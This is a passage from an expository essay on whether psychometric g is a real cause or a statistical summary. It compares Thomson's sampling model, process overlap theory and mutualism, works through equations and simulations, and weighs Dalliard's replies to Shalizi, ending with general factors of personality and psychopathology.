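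| 11 | 378 | 333 | 0.634 | 0.634 |

The formula is never off by more than 0.03. A high loading here means a test uses a lot of the pool and has few abilities of its own.

Shalizi also ran the standard test of whether one factor is enough to account for the correlations. It gave a chi-squared of 38.41 on 44 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.709, so data from a true one-factor model would fit at least this badly about 71 percent of the time. The random correlations of the previous section failed this test, but here it does not reveal that the one-factor model is wrong.

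The 0.478 was higher than usual. Across a thousand repetitions with fresh draws, the factor's share averaged 0.290, with a standard deviation of 0.066. The formula gives an average of about 0.295. That is close to the roughly one third that Shalizi gives as typical of real intelligence tests, but the match means little because Shalizi chose the range of 1 to 500.

Finding that the factor runs in families would not show that it is a single cause. Shalizi points out that if each of the thousands of abilities is partly heritable, then any weighted sum of them, including the factor, is partly heritable too.

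### When one factor fits too well

Shalizi concedes that *g* appears too strongly in this simulation. Real test batteries, including the Wechsler scales, fail the one-factor test that the simulated scores easily pass. Verbal tests correlate with one another more than their loadings on a general factor predict, and so do spatial tests. Simple sampling does not produce such clusters.

This is a good objection to simple sampling, but it doesn't favor Spearman's original theory, which predicts the same correlations and fails on the same data. Adding group factors fixed that theory, and adding more pools of bonds fixes sampling in the same way.

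A sampling model can have three pools of 500 independent bonds, one shared, one verbal and one spatial. Every test draws 258 bonds at random from the shared pool and 408 from the verbal or spatial pool, depending on its type. Two verbal tests have about 133 shared-pool bonds and 333 verbal bonds in common, so they correlate at 466/666, or about 0.7. A verbal and a spatial test have only about 133 bonds in common, so they correlate at about 0.2. These are the same correlations as in the earlier example with two independent abilities. The tetrad condition fails, as it does in real data, and the model still has 1,500 independent causes.

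Thomson allowed for sub-pools of this sort, and according to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, Bartholomew and colleagues generalised his model to several latent factors. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) argues that the bonds model can compete with Spearman's on equal terms and that the two cannot be distinguished statistically. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013), shows how to fit the bonds model to data but stresses that the two models imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

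That impossibility may hold only for correlations. In the notes *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests looking at the geometry of the scores. If a few factors produce the scores on many tests, people's expected scores must lie on a flat surface with only as many dimensions as there are factors. This restriction doesn't seem to apply if there are more bonds than tests. Shalizi offers this as an idea for somebody to work out and isn't sure it survives scrutiny.

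### What the bonds might be

*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) makes the more basic objection that Thomson's simple model assumes *g* instead of doing without it. Any bond can help with any test, so each bond is already a small piece of general ability. Tredoux also argues that chance doesn't explain the correlations, because the fractions $p_i$ are fixed properties of the tests and amount to loadings. Thomson also never settled on what a bond was, or explained how a mind would find the right bonds for a problem and combine their partial answers.

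Much of this is fair as a claim about the simple model, in which the total of the bonds meets every algebraic requirement for *g*. It's less fair as a claim about overlap in general. No die in the 1916 experiment counted towards more than half of the tests, and the scores still met Spearman's criterion. Thomson seems never to have quite settled the matter. Tredoux quotes him conceding, in his obituary of Spearman, that "Probably there is a general factor of intelligence", and notes that the last edition of Thomson's book dropped similar concessions.

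In their *process overlap theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) try to identify the bonds. They divide mental processes into *domain-specific* ones, such as verbal or spatial processes, and *domain-general* executive ones, which direct attention, keep a goal in mind and suppress distractions. Tests of many kinds draw on the executive processes, which makes all the correlations positive. Tests of the same kind also share domain-specific processes, which produces the clusters. No single process is necessary for every item on every test. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude in *What Is IQ?* that IQ is a formative index of several abilities.

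The theory also departs from Thomson's simple sums. Strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but strength in spatial processes can't make up for weak executive ones. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_g-b_g)}}\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_s-b_s)}}$$

where $\theta_g$ and $\theta_s$ are the person's executive and domain-specific ability for the item, and $b_g$ and $b_s$ are the item's difficulty on each. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty on both counts has a probability of one half for each part and one quarter overall. Unlimited verbal ability would raise that only to one half.

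Conway, Kovacs and colleagues tested the idea by simulation in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. They simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 independent processes, 50 each for executive attention, fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), verbal ability and spatial ability. Nine tests, each with 100 items, sampled from these processes. On average, a verbal or spatial item used 6 executive processes and 14 of its own kind, while a fluid reasoning item used 14 executive processes and 6 of its own kind.

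The standard modern model, with *g* above three broad abilities, fitted the resulting scores very well (averaged over 200 runs, chi-squared was 26.47 on 24 degrees of freedom). Fluid reasoning had the strongest loading on *g*, which was inevitable because its items drew so heavily on executive processes. So a sampling model can reproduce the hierarchy that simple sampling does not produce.

Tredoux's complaint still partly applies to this simulation. An item uses only a few executive processes, but a test has 100 items, and the chance that none of them uses a given executive process is about three in a million, even for a verbal test. In effect, every test draws on all fifty processes. The pool differs from a general ability because the fifty processes vary independently of one another. If they varied together in real people, the pool would effectively be a general ability.

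This implies that separate executive processes should each account for a separate part of *g*. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues added tests of three of them to the simulation: inhibition (holding back a habitual response), updating the contents of working memory, and shifting between tasks. Each explained about 16 percent of the variance in *g*, and together they explained 48 percent. But when the researchers reanalysed three real data sets, with 243, 234 and 945 people, only one of the executive measures accounted for any variance in *g* that the others didn't. They attribute the discrepancy largely to methodological problems in the earlier studies. This is plausible, because laboratory attention tasks are notoriously poor at measuring differences between people, but these data still don't directly support the theory's central claim.

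*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) reanalysed another data set, with tasks for inhibition, shifting and removing items from working memory. The factors that showed a moderate correlation reflected general processing speed. That is awkward for process overlap theory, since psychologists have long proposed general processing speed as one candidate for *g*.

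## Mutualism: traits that strengthen one another without a common cause

In a sampling model the elementary abilities stay independent, and scores correlate only because tests draw on overlapping sets of them. If psychologists could measure each ability on its own, the positive manifold would disappear. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed an explanation in which the abilities themselves become correlated, so measuring them separately would not remove the correlations. The abilities start out undeveloped and uncorrelated, then help one another grow. A good short-term memory, for instance, helps a child find better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient.

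The mathematics comes from ecology. Lakes with clear water may also have more kinds of fish and plants, and a factor analysis of many such measurements could well produce a general factor of lake quality. Ecologists would not need a hidden quantity to explain it, because species in a lake affect one another. Van der Maas and colleagues treat abilities as species that mostly help each other.

### The growth equation

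The model gives the rate at which ability $i$ grows:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\,x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the current level of the ability, $a_i$ sets its speed of growth, and $K_i$ is the limit it would reach alone, which van der Maas and colleagues interpret mainly as a biological constraint. The first term is *logistic growth*, in which a low ability grows roughly in proportion to its level, then slows as it approaches $K_i$. The second term adds the growth contributed by the other abilities, where $M_{ij}$ is the strength of ability $j$'s effect on ability $i$. Starting levels, speeds and limits differ between people, but the weights $M_{ij}$ are the same for everyone.

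Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Both terms contain $a_i x_i/K_i$, so for any ability above zero we can divide by it, which leaves

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}x_j$$

Each ability settles at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. For all the abilities at once this is $x = K + Mx$, and solving for $x$ gives the steady state

$$x = (I-M)^{-1}K$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Starting levels and speeds have dropped out, so adult differences depend only on the limits and the weights.

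The inverse equals $I + M + M^2 + \dots$ as long as that sum converges. The first term gives the effect of an ability's own limit, the second adds the direct effects of the other limits, the third adds effects that pass through one intermediate ability, and so on. If no weight is negative, every entry in the sum is zero or positive, so raising a limit raises some abilities and lowers none. Independent limits therefore can't produce a negative correlation between any two abilities.

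### Ten abilities with independent limits

Take ten abilities whose limits are independent and have equal variance, and let every weight equal $m$. The steady state becomes

$$x_i = \frac{1}{1+m}\,(K_i + cS), \qquad c=\frac{m}{1-9m}$$

where $S$ is the sum of the person's ten limits. Two abilities share the term $cS$, and each one's own limit is also part of $S$. With the variance of a limit set to 1, and leaving out the factor in front, their covariance is $2c+10c^2$ and the variance of each is $1+2c+10c^2$. The correlation is the first divided by the second.

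| Weight $m$ | Average level, as a multiple of the average limit | Correlation | PC1 | Each other component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.21 | 29% | 7.9% |
| 0.08 | 3.6 | 0.58 | 62% | 4.2% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.92 | 93% | 0.8% |

PC1 weights all ten abilities equally, so a person's score on it depends only on $S$, the sum of ten unrelated limits. One person may score high because of an unusually high limit for memory, and another because of an unusually high limit for language. Like the total of Thomson's bonds, the sum predicts performance on every test but isn't a single quantity in the brain.

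The system becomes unstable at $m = 1/9$. Each round of help is $9m$ times the size of the one before, so at 1/9 the rounds stop shrinking and their sum is no longer finite. At or above this threshold, abilities grow without bound, which the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction". The threshold falls as abilities are added, to 1/15 for sixteen of them, so a small weight can have a strong effect in a large system. If the positive weights are unequal, the system is stable when every eigenvalue of $M$ is smaller than 1 in magnitude.

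Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities, independent limits and every weight at 0.05. The correlations were near 0.5 (the formula gives 0.51), and a one-factor model fitted well. The positive manifold also appeared when they drew the weights at random and nearly a fifth were negative, although fitting the scores then took more than one factor.

Real tests form clusters, and unequal weights between abilities also produce clusters. The researchers divided the sixteen abilities into four groups, with weights of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. Models with one, two or three factors did not fit the scores, but a model with four group factors and a general factor did, with a chi-squared of 93.2 on 100 degrees of freedom.

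In another simulation, one ability strongly influenced all the others, and in a reversed version all the others strongly influenced it. That ability had the highest loading on the general factor both times. A researcher therefore can't tell from a high loading whether an ability drives the others' growth or mostly benefits from it.

A mutualism model with independent limits doesn't explain why tests with higher loadings on *g* also tend to be more heritable. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by letting the genetic parts of the limits correlate slightly, between 0.01 and 0.09, and they acknowledge that correlated limits undermine the idea of the model.

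### One correlation table, several causes

At $m = 0.08$ in the mutualism model, every pair of the ten abilities correlates at 0.58. A single general factor on which every test loads at 0.76 gives the same correlation matrix, since 0.76 squared is about 0.58. So does a sampling model in which each test draws on 58 percent of the bonds. Principal component analysis and factor analysis start from that matrix, so neither can distinguish the three models.

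The exact match depends on equal weights. Van der Maas and colleagues note that some other arrangements, such as abilities that help one another in a circle, match no factor model, so a correlation table could in principle favour one explanation over the other. But ten abilities have 90 possible weights and only 45 correlations, so a researcher who can choose the weights freely has far too much room to fit the data. Researchers can test mutualism on such data only after restricting the weights for independent reasons.

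The theories differ more in how they describe development. If a general ability drives all the others, vocabulary has no effect of its own on reasoning. Under mutualism, vocabulary does affect reasoning, and the correlations between abilities should strengthen as children grow.

### Does the general factor strengthen with age?

Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, tested whether *g* strengthens with age, as mutualism predicts, in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. He measured the strength of *g* by *omega hierarchical*, the share of variance in the total score due to the general factor. It rose only weakly from age 2.5 to about 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests each age group took. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, but noted important limitations.

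This counts against a slow build-up through childhood. It is weaker evidence against a build-up in the first two years, which the data don't cover. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a study of infants aged 7 and 12 months whose test scores correlated with one another much less than older children's do. They had also simulated an early *g*. When they raised all the weights among sixteen abilities from 0.05 to 0.065, the first eigenvalue peaked before average ability had begun to rise.

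Stronger weights also push the correlations too high, however. At a weight of 0.065, just under the threshold of 1/15, the steady-state formula gives correlations of 0.99 and abilities that settle at forty times their limits. Real tests correlate nowhere near that strongly. The equal-weight model can have an early general factor or ordinary correlations, but stronger weights alone won't give it both.

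Gignac's second objection, in 2016, concerned the correlations that remain after accounting for *g*. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, he thought it very unlikely that abilities which help one another directly would correlate exactly as a single factor predicts. Under mutualism, he expected some positive correlation to be left over, but he found none in several data sets. Van der Maas and Kan replied in *Comment on “Residual group-level factor associations”* (2016) that simulations show the main premise to be incorrect. The ten-ability example supports their reply, since a single factor accounts for its correlations exactly. But that example has perfectly equal weights, which nobody expects of real abilities, so it shows that mutualism can leave no remainder, not that this is likely.

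### Vocabulary and reasoning over time

A more direct test follows the same people. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a test of reasoning with visual patterns. They tested 566 of them again, on average a year and a half later. For each ability they modelled the change between the two sessions as

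$$\Delta Y = \beta Y_1 + \gamma X_1$$

plus a constant and an error, where $Y_1$ is the person's first score on that ability and $X_1$ the first score on the other one. The coefficient $\gamma$, called the coupling, corresponds roughly to a weight in $M$.

Kievit and colleagues compared three models. In the *g* model, a general ability produced both scores at each session, with no direct links between the two. In the *investment theory* model, reasoning helped vocabulary grow but not the reverse. The mutualism model had coupling in both directions and fitted almost perfectly, with a chi-squared of 0.13 on 2 degrees of freedom, compared with 26.3 for the investment model and 30.1 for the *g* model, each on 3 degrees of freedom. People with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning (a standardised coupling of 0.20), and people with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary (0.14). Kievit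 and colleagues still think it most likely that *g* and mutualism operate together, and they acknowledge that a *g* model based on two tests is rather simple.

Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, argue that the coupling is probably *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusual scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose two people have the same reasoning score, but one has a large vocabulary and the other a small one. Because the two abilities correlate, the person with the large vocabulary is probably better at reasoning than the score suggests and scored low by chance. That person's reasoning score will tend to rise on the next test, even if no ability has changed.

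In the reanalysis, vocabulary and reasoning correlated at 0.374 in the first session. The association between vocabulary and later gains in reasoning was 0.203 with initial reasoning held constant, and each standard deviation of initial reasoning went with a change in reasoning of −0.602. The total association between vocabulary and gains in reasoning was therefore 0.203 − 0.374 × 0.602, or −0.02. People with larger vocabularies did not gain more in reasoning overall, only in comparison with people who had the same initial reasoning score.

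That undermines the 2017 evidence but doesn't show that mutualism is false. In the growth equation, an ability grows more slowly as it nears its ceiling, so the theory predicts that vocabulary affects growth in reasoning among people who currently reason equally well, which is the effect Kievit and colleagues estimated. But noisy measurements of two stable, correlated abilities would produce the same coefficient.

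Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, repeated the study with 227 children tested at about ages 6, 7 and 8. The mutualism model again fit better than the *g* model. Coupling estimates were higher than in the 2017 study, as that paper had predicted for younger children, at 0.33 and 0.45 from vocabulary to reasoning and 0.22 and 0.28 in the other direction. To check that their procedure could identify the *g* model when it was true, the researchers generated 1,000 data sets from one version of it, and the procedure correctly selected that model in 999.

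These data also withstand Sorjonen and colleagues' arithmetic better. Over the first interval, the coupling from vocabulary to reasoning was 0.33, and the effect of initial reasoning on its own change was −0.27. That negative effect is multiplied by the correlation between the two abilities, which can't exceed 1, so it can't cancel the coupling. The same is true in the other direction (0.22 and −0.19). Children who were ahead in one ability did tend to gain more in the other. The cause is still uncertain, because a good school or an attentive parent could raise both abilities.

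Results from other samples are mixed. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* followed children from age 7 to 13, some with a language disorder, and found couplings of 0.13 to 0.28 in both directions. Fiedler, Barton and Kipman (2025), in *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement*, tested German primary-school pupils four times and found only a one-way relationship between reasoning and mathematics.

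Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and reported that reasoning and associative learning (forming connections between pieces of information) reinforce each other. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) questioned this in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*. They simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models. One reproduced a positive effect of learning on later reasoning, but the reverse effect was not significant. Two models with the time order reversed implied that the abilities weaken each other, and a fourth showed no effect. The fifth included no direct influence between the abilities. All five fitted the data excellently. Repeated testing narrows the choice of models, but several causal accounts can still match the same correlations.

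### What training one ability would add

Suppose tutoring raises one of the ten scores by one standard deviation. The models that all gave a correlation of 0.58 make different predictions about the other nine.

| Model | What the tutoring changes | Gain on each other test, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Only the tutored test's specific part | 0 |
| Common cause | The general ability itself | 1 |
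| Sampling | Every bond behind the tutored test, equally | 0.58, at once |
| Mutualism | The limit of the tutored ability | 0.22, once the others have had time to grow |

At $m = 0.05$ the mutualism figure is only 0.08. Weak transfer is therefore compatible with a fairly large first component, and *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that transfer in children's development is often weak and limited to related abilities. The timing of the gains would be more informative than their size, because under mutualism they should arrive late and continue to spread after the tutoring ends. An experimenter would therefore need to test all the abilities repeatedly for months or years.

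A null result from a training study would be harder to interpret. The steady state doesn't depend on starting levels, so if tutoring raises an ability without raising its limit, the gain fades, along with any benefit to other abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues therefore expect that training working memory or processing speed may not raise general intelligence, even though both correlate highly with *g*. A null result would fit their model, but it would also fit a general ability that the training didn't affect. They suggest that the best way to refute their model would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with *g*.

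## What defenders of a real general factor reply

The sampling and mutualism models prove that a general factor can appear without a general ability. Defenders of *g* can accept that, because their case rests on more than the size of the first factor. Arthur Jensen, their leading modern figure, devoted most of the nearly 700 pages of *The g Factor* (1998) to other evidence, including genetics, brain measurements, reaction times and the prediction of success at school and work. Shalizi nevertheless wrote in *g, a Statistical Myth* that nobody seemed to have argued for *g* except by invalid reasoning from factor analysis. In *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* (2013), the blogger Dalliard objected to that remark, to Shalizi's account of why tests correlate, and to the use of sampling models against *g*.

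### Do tests correlate only by design?

Shalizi says that intelligence tests correlate "because that's how we design tests", and that the evidence for a common factor is therefore circular. Psychologists write several tests that seem to call for intelligence, show that they correlate, and extract a common factor. They then accept new tests that correlate well with that factor, and cite the high correlations among accepted tests as evidence for it. Shalizi guesses that psychologists would now reject any test that correlated poorly with the Wechsler scales, however much intelligence in the ordinary sense it required.

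This is a fair complaint about how psychologists validate tests. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. A high correlation with an older test establishes neither. But Shalizi also uses the circularity to explain the positive manifold, and that explanation fails if batteries whose designers saw no value in *g* show the same pattern.

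Dalliard lists many test batteries that were designed to measure separate abilities but whose tests turned out to correlate positively. In 1938 the psychologist Louis Thurstone claimed to have tests of seven independent abilities, and critics soon showed that the tests correlated. The developers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery thought *g* a statistical artefact and aimed to measure nine broad abilities. All the correlations among its 29 subtests are positive, from 0.046 to 0.728, and when John Carroll reanalysed the data, most subtests loaded more heavily on *g* than on the ability they were meant to measure. J. P. Guilford, who proposed up to 160 abilities, reported that up to a quarter of the correlations between diverse tests were indistinguishable from zero. But most of his subjects were university students, and a narrow range of ability lowers correlations. A 1988 reanalysis that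 corrected for this and similar problems found only positive correlations.

Two other examples come from tests that nobody had designed to agree. A study of twins raised apart gave them and many of their relatives 42 tests from three separately developed batteries, and all 861 correlations were positive. Another study gave 150 children 27 tasks based on those of Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops and had no interest in ranking them. Every task loaded on one factor, with loadings from 0.32 to 0.80, although Dalliard notes that the sample included extra children with mild intellectual disabilities, which inflates correlations.

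Dalliard is right on this point. Dropping weak tests can enlarge a first factor, as it did for Shalizi's random numbers, but it can't explain why people who set out to build independent tests, such as Thurstone, kept failing. The positive manifold needs an explanation, but Thomson's overlapping bonds and van der Maas's mutual help between abilities were attempts to provide one, so Thurstone's failure supports a single ability no more than it supports either of them. The definition of "cognitive" could also still make the argument circular. Dalliard dismisses Howard Gardner's "bodily-kinesthetic intelligence" as a talent with little intellectual content. That may be right, but somebody has to decide which abilities count as cognitive without first looking at the correlations.

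### The same factor from different batteries

Shalizi also said that a different battery would give a different common factor, and that the two would agree only by luck. Wendy Johnson and colleagues had already tested this in 2004 on the three batteries from the twin study, and the three general factors correlated completely. *Still just 1 g* (Johnson and colleagues, 2008) repeated the test with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which emphasised perception and dexterity and had few verbal tests. The general factors correlated at 0.95 or more, except in comparisons with the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the correlation was as low as 0.77. That test consists of four very similar sets of pattern puzzles.

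This is strong evidence that *g* doesn't depend on one battery's choice of tests, and it contradicts what Shalizi said. Dalliard thinks it also contradicts the sampling model, but that model predicts it. If all tests draw at random on one pool of bonds, the factor behind any battery is the total of the pool, so any two batteries have the same factor.

Mutualism gives the same result. If we split the ten abilities of the earlier example, with weights of 0.08, into two batteries of five, every correlation is 0.58, within and between batteries. A single factor therefore accounts for all the correlations, and the two batteries' factors correlate at exactly 1. Their first principal components, which also contain variance specific to each test, correlate at 0.87.

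Even two independent abilities can produce close agreement if the batteries mix them in similar proportions. If two batteries each have three verbal and three spatial tests, with the earlier correlations of 0.7 within a kind and 0.2 between kinds, their first components correlate at 0.9 without any general ability. The first components of a battery of six verbal tests and one of six spatial tests would correlate at only 0.27. The observed agreement therefore rules out narrow, accidental overlaps but not a broad pool. The weaker agreement for the Cattell test fits either view, since four puzzles of one type measure skill at that type of puzzle as well as anything general.

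General factors also agree less when the tests behind them differ more in content. Kaufman and colleagues (2012) compared the general factor of cognitive tests with that of school achievement tests. The two were not identical, but they correlated at 0.83 on average, and the correlation rose with age from about 0.77 to 0.94.

### Prediction

Jensen called *g* the "active ingredient" of IQ tests because it accounts for most of their predictive power. In large studies of US Air Force personnel, *g* was the best predictor of performance in training and on the job, and tests tailored to each specialty added little or nothing. A British study measured *g* at age 11 and compared it with national exam results about five years later. It explained about 59 percent of the differences in mathematics and 18 percent in art and design. With *g* held constant, verbal ability explained another 2.2 percent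 on average across 25 subjects.

Dalliard argues that this would be very surprising if mental abilities were really independent and *g* were an artefact. The sampling model, however, predicts it. Suppose an exam draws at random on a fraction $q$ of the bonds. The total of the bonds then explains a fraction $q$ of the variance in exam results, so mathematics would use 59 percent of the pool and art 18 percent. By the earlier formula for two tests, a test that draws on a fraction $p$ correlates with the exam at $\sqrt{p}\,\sqrt{q}$, which is the test's loading on *g* multiplied by a constant. Tests with higher loadings therefore predict better, as Dalliard reports. Once the total is known, an individual test adds nothing on average, because it correlates with the exam only through the total. Mutualism has a similar consequence for any outcome that depends on many of the abilities.

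Predicting outcomes is also not enough to show that a factor is a cause. Shalizi imagines a score that combines IQ, physical fitness and good looks. All three correlate with success in life and with one another, so the combined score would probably predict success better than IQ does. We could then attribute the score to a single factor called *arete*, the Greek word for excellence, but hardly anyone would believe that *arete* made people fit, clever and handsome.

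### Heredity, training and brain damage

Shalizi argues that heritability can't distinguish between the models either, because any sum of heritable quantities is heritable, including the total of Thomson's bonds. Height is about 80 percent heritable in developed countries, and the level of triglycerides, a fat in the blood, about 50 percent. Their sum is also heritable, but it is meaningless.

That refutes the argument from the heritability of *g* alone, but Dalliard has two better ones. The first is the link between loadings and heritability, which was already a problem for the mutualism model. Measurement error could explain some of this link, because it lowers both a test's loading and its heritability. The second is harder to explain with the rival models. A 2004 review that Dalliard quotes puts the *genetic correlation* between mental abilities, which is the correlation between the genetic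 influences on them, close to 1.0.

If every bond has its own genes and is equally heritable, two tests share genetic influences only through the bonds they share. Their genetic correlation then equals their ordinary correlation, apart from measurement error, so tests that correlate at 0.58 would also have a genetic correlation of 0.58. The genetic correlation in the mutualism example is also 0.58, and it rises only to 0.74 if the genetic parts of all the limits correlate at 0.09, the most that van der Maas and colleagues allowed.

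If the true value is close to 1, the simple versions of both models are wrong about the genes. The review relied on work from the 1990s, which is a reason for caution. Shared genes also would not have to act through a single ability, because genes that affect the growth of neurons everywhere could influence many separate abilities. Such genes would be a common cause, but not what most people mean by general intelligence.

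Practice raises scores most on the tests with the lowest loadings on the general factor, and training working memory improves the trained skills without improving others. Jensen called such gains "hollow". Weak transfer fits the mutualism model, but defenders of the sampling model have to assume that practice mostly improves skills specific to the practised test.

Jensen thought brain damage was an even bigger problem for sampling theory. An injury can destroy one ability and spare another, even when the two correlate highly in the population. In the earlier example with 1,000 bonds, losing every bond behind test 1 would also remove about 518 of the 640 behind test 2. Jensen instead compared the abilities to two electric motors that run off one battery. Both slow down as the battery fades, but a fault in one motor doesn't affect the other.

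Mutualism also has trouble here if abilities keep supporting one another in adult life. With ten abilities and weights of 0.08, losing one would lower the average level of the rest from 3.6 to 2.8 times their limits. This problem disappears if the support matters only during growth. Shalizi draws the opposite lesson from the same patients, since injuries have revealed many specific links between abilities that no factor analysis had predicted. The two readings are compatible, because a shared influence like the battery can explain why abilities correlate across people without explaining much about how the mind is built.

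The remaining biological evidence does little to distinguish a real general factor from a total of many separate abilities. *g* has small to moderate correlations with brain size, grey and white matter volume, and nerve conduction speed. These correlations fit Jensen's hypothesis that *g* is the overall speed or efficiency of the brain, but a total of many separate abilities would also correlate with anything that helped most of them.

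### Summary, predictor or cause

Dalliard concludes, "Sampling does not disprove *g*." Height is the sum of the lengths of many bones, but it is still a single dimension on which people differ and natural selection can act. A sampling model that fitted all the evidence would need a stable pool of shared bonds that resisted training and accounted for most of the heritability and predictive power of test scores. Dalliard says such a pool would in many ways be no different from a unitary *g*.

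This is a good defence of *g* as a summary and as a predictor. The summary is a weighted total of test scores, which can be computed for any battery with a positive manifold. That *g* also predicts outcomes is a further claim, which data could refute and the evidence supports. But *g* can serve both purposes without existing apart from the scores. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) gives the example of socioeconomic status, a formative variable that researchers compute from income, education and neighbourhood, and that may predict health well.

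To call *g* a cause is to say that it exists independently of the tests and produces the scores. Borsboom and colleagues argue that users of factor models are committed to this claim, even if they don't accept it. These users estimate a person's intelligence and admit that the estimate may be wrong, so there has to be something for it to be wrong about. A weighted total of test scores can't be wrong in that way. Strictly, it also becomes a new variable whenever the tests change, and then it makes no sense to ask whether two batteries measure the same thing.

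Even if general intelligence is a real cause of differences between people, it need not be a cause within any one person. Borsboom and colleagues imagine Albert Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but general intelligence isn't a cause at any step.

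Peter Molenaar and colleagues simulated people whose scores over time followed different models, with one factor for one person, two for another, and so on. At any given moment, a model with only one or two factors fitted the differences between people excellently, although most individuals had some other structure. This weakens the comparison with height. Platform shoes help Einstein reach a shelf just as replacing him with a taller man would, but nobody has shown that intelligence works the same way within and between people.

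Philosophers and psychologists still dispute whether a cause can operate only between people. Weinberger (2015) argued that a latent variable must act within individuals to be a cause. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), crediting the argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models.

Shalizi and Dalliard therefore differ more in tone than in substance. Shalizi accepts that IQ has some predictive power and, in his stopped-watch analogy, that a single hidden variable could conceivably lie behind the correlations. Dalliard accepts that *g* may consist of many parts in the brain. Dalliard's most direct evidence about cause is the genetic correlations and the selective effects of brain damage.

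### Personality, where the answers can flatter

Some psychologists have also proposed a general factor of personality. Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. People who score toward the desirable end of one trait tend to do so on the others, and Rushton and Irwing suggested in 2009 that there is a single higher-order factor above all five, as *g* is above mental abilities.

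Revelle and Wilt (2009), in *Is there a general factor of personality?*, answer "Probably not". They reject the size of the first factor as a measure of a general factor and use omega hierarchical instead, as Gignac did for mental tests. Omega hierarchical ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 in four sets of ability tests, but only from 0.29 to 0.35 in four sets of personality scales.

They also show how scoring can create a spurious general factor. They simulated 24 variables arranged in a circle, so that neighbours correlate positively and opposites negatively. Omega was 0.03, but reversing the scoring of 12 variables raised it to 0.85. Reversal can't change the eigenvalues, so if the loadings are about 0.6, as in their plot, the first two components each explain about 21 percent of the variance both before and after. Omega rises because opposite variables cancelled in the total score before the reversal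 and add up after it. Some correlations remain negative, down to about −0.35, so anyone who looked at the correlation matrix would see that the general factor was spurious. An omega of 0.85 is not sufficient evidence of a general factor when the researcher has decided which end of each scale counts as high.

People may also answer personality questionnaires so as to look good. Someone who does will agree with "Like order" and disagree with "Avoid contact with others", whatever they are really like, which makes scales for unrelated traits correlate. *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* describes a remedy, which is to reword items until neither answer looks better. "Like order" becomes "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order." In an experiment reported in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, members of the public wrote neutral items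 in 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers tentatively concluded that scales made from the best items matched professional ones and were more independent of one another, but they wanted further trials.

One account attributes the correlations among personality traits to a common cause in how people fill in questionnaires, not in their personalities. The dispute continues. *Is there a meaningful general factor of personality?* (Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu, 2021) cites Ashton and colleagues as holding that there is no factor above the Big Five traits.

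### Mental disorders

People who have one mental disorder often have others. In 2014 Caspi and colleagues proposed a general factor of psychopathology, *p*, which they described as a tendency to have persistent psychiatric problems of several kinds at once. Van Bork, Epskamp and colleagues (2017), in *What is the p-factor of psychopathology?*, reply that here too, finding such a factor adds nothing to the long-known fact that disorders correlate. But like Dalliard, they consider the manifold a remarkable and robust finding that calls for an explanation.

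Caspi and colleagues compared two models, both with narrower factors for internalising problems (such as anxiety), externalising problems (such as aggression) and disordered thought. In the first, every symptom depends directly on *p*, and the three narrower factors are independent of it. The second lets the three correlate, which is equivalent to placing *p* above them to explain the correlations. The first model fitted slightly better, with an error index of 0.025 against 0.027. Van Bork and colleagues cite simulations in which such indices tended to favour the first model even when the data came from the second. Yet the choice of model changes what "internalising" means, because it is unrelated to *p* in the first and partly a product of it in the second.

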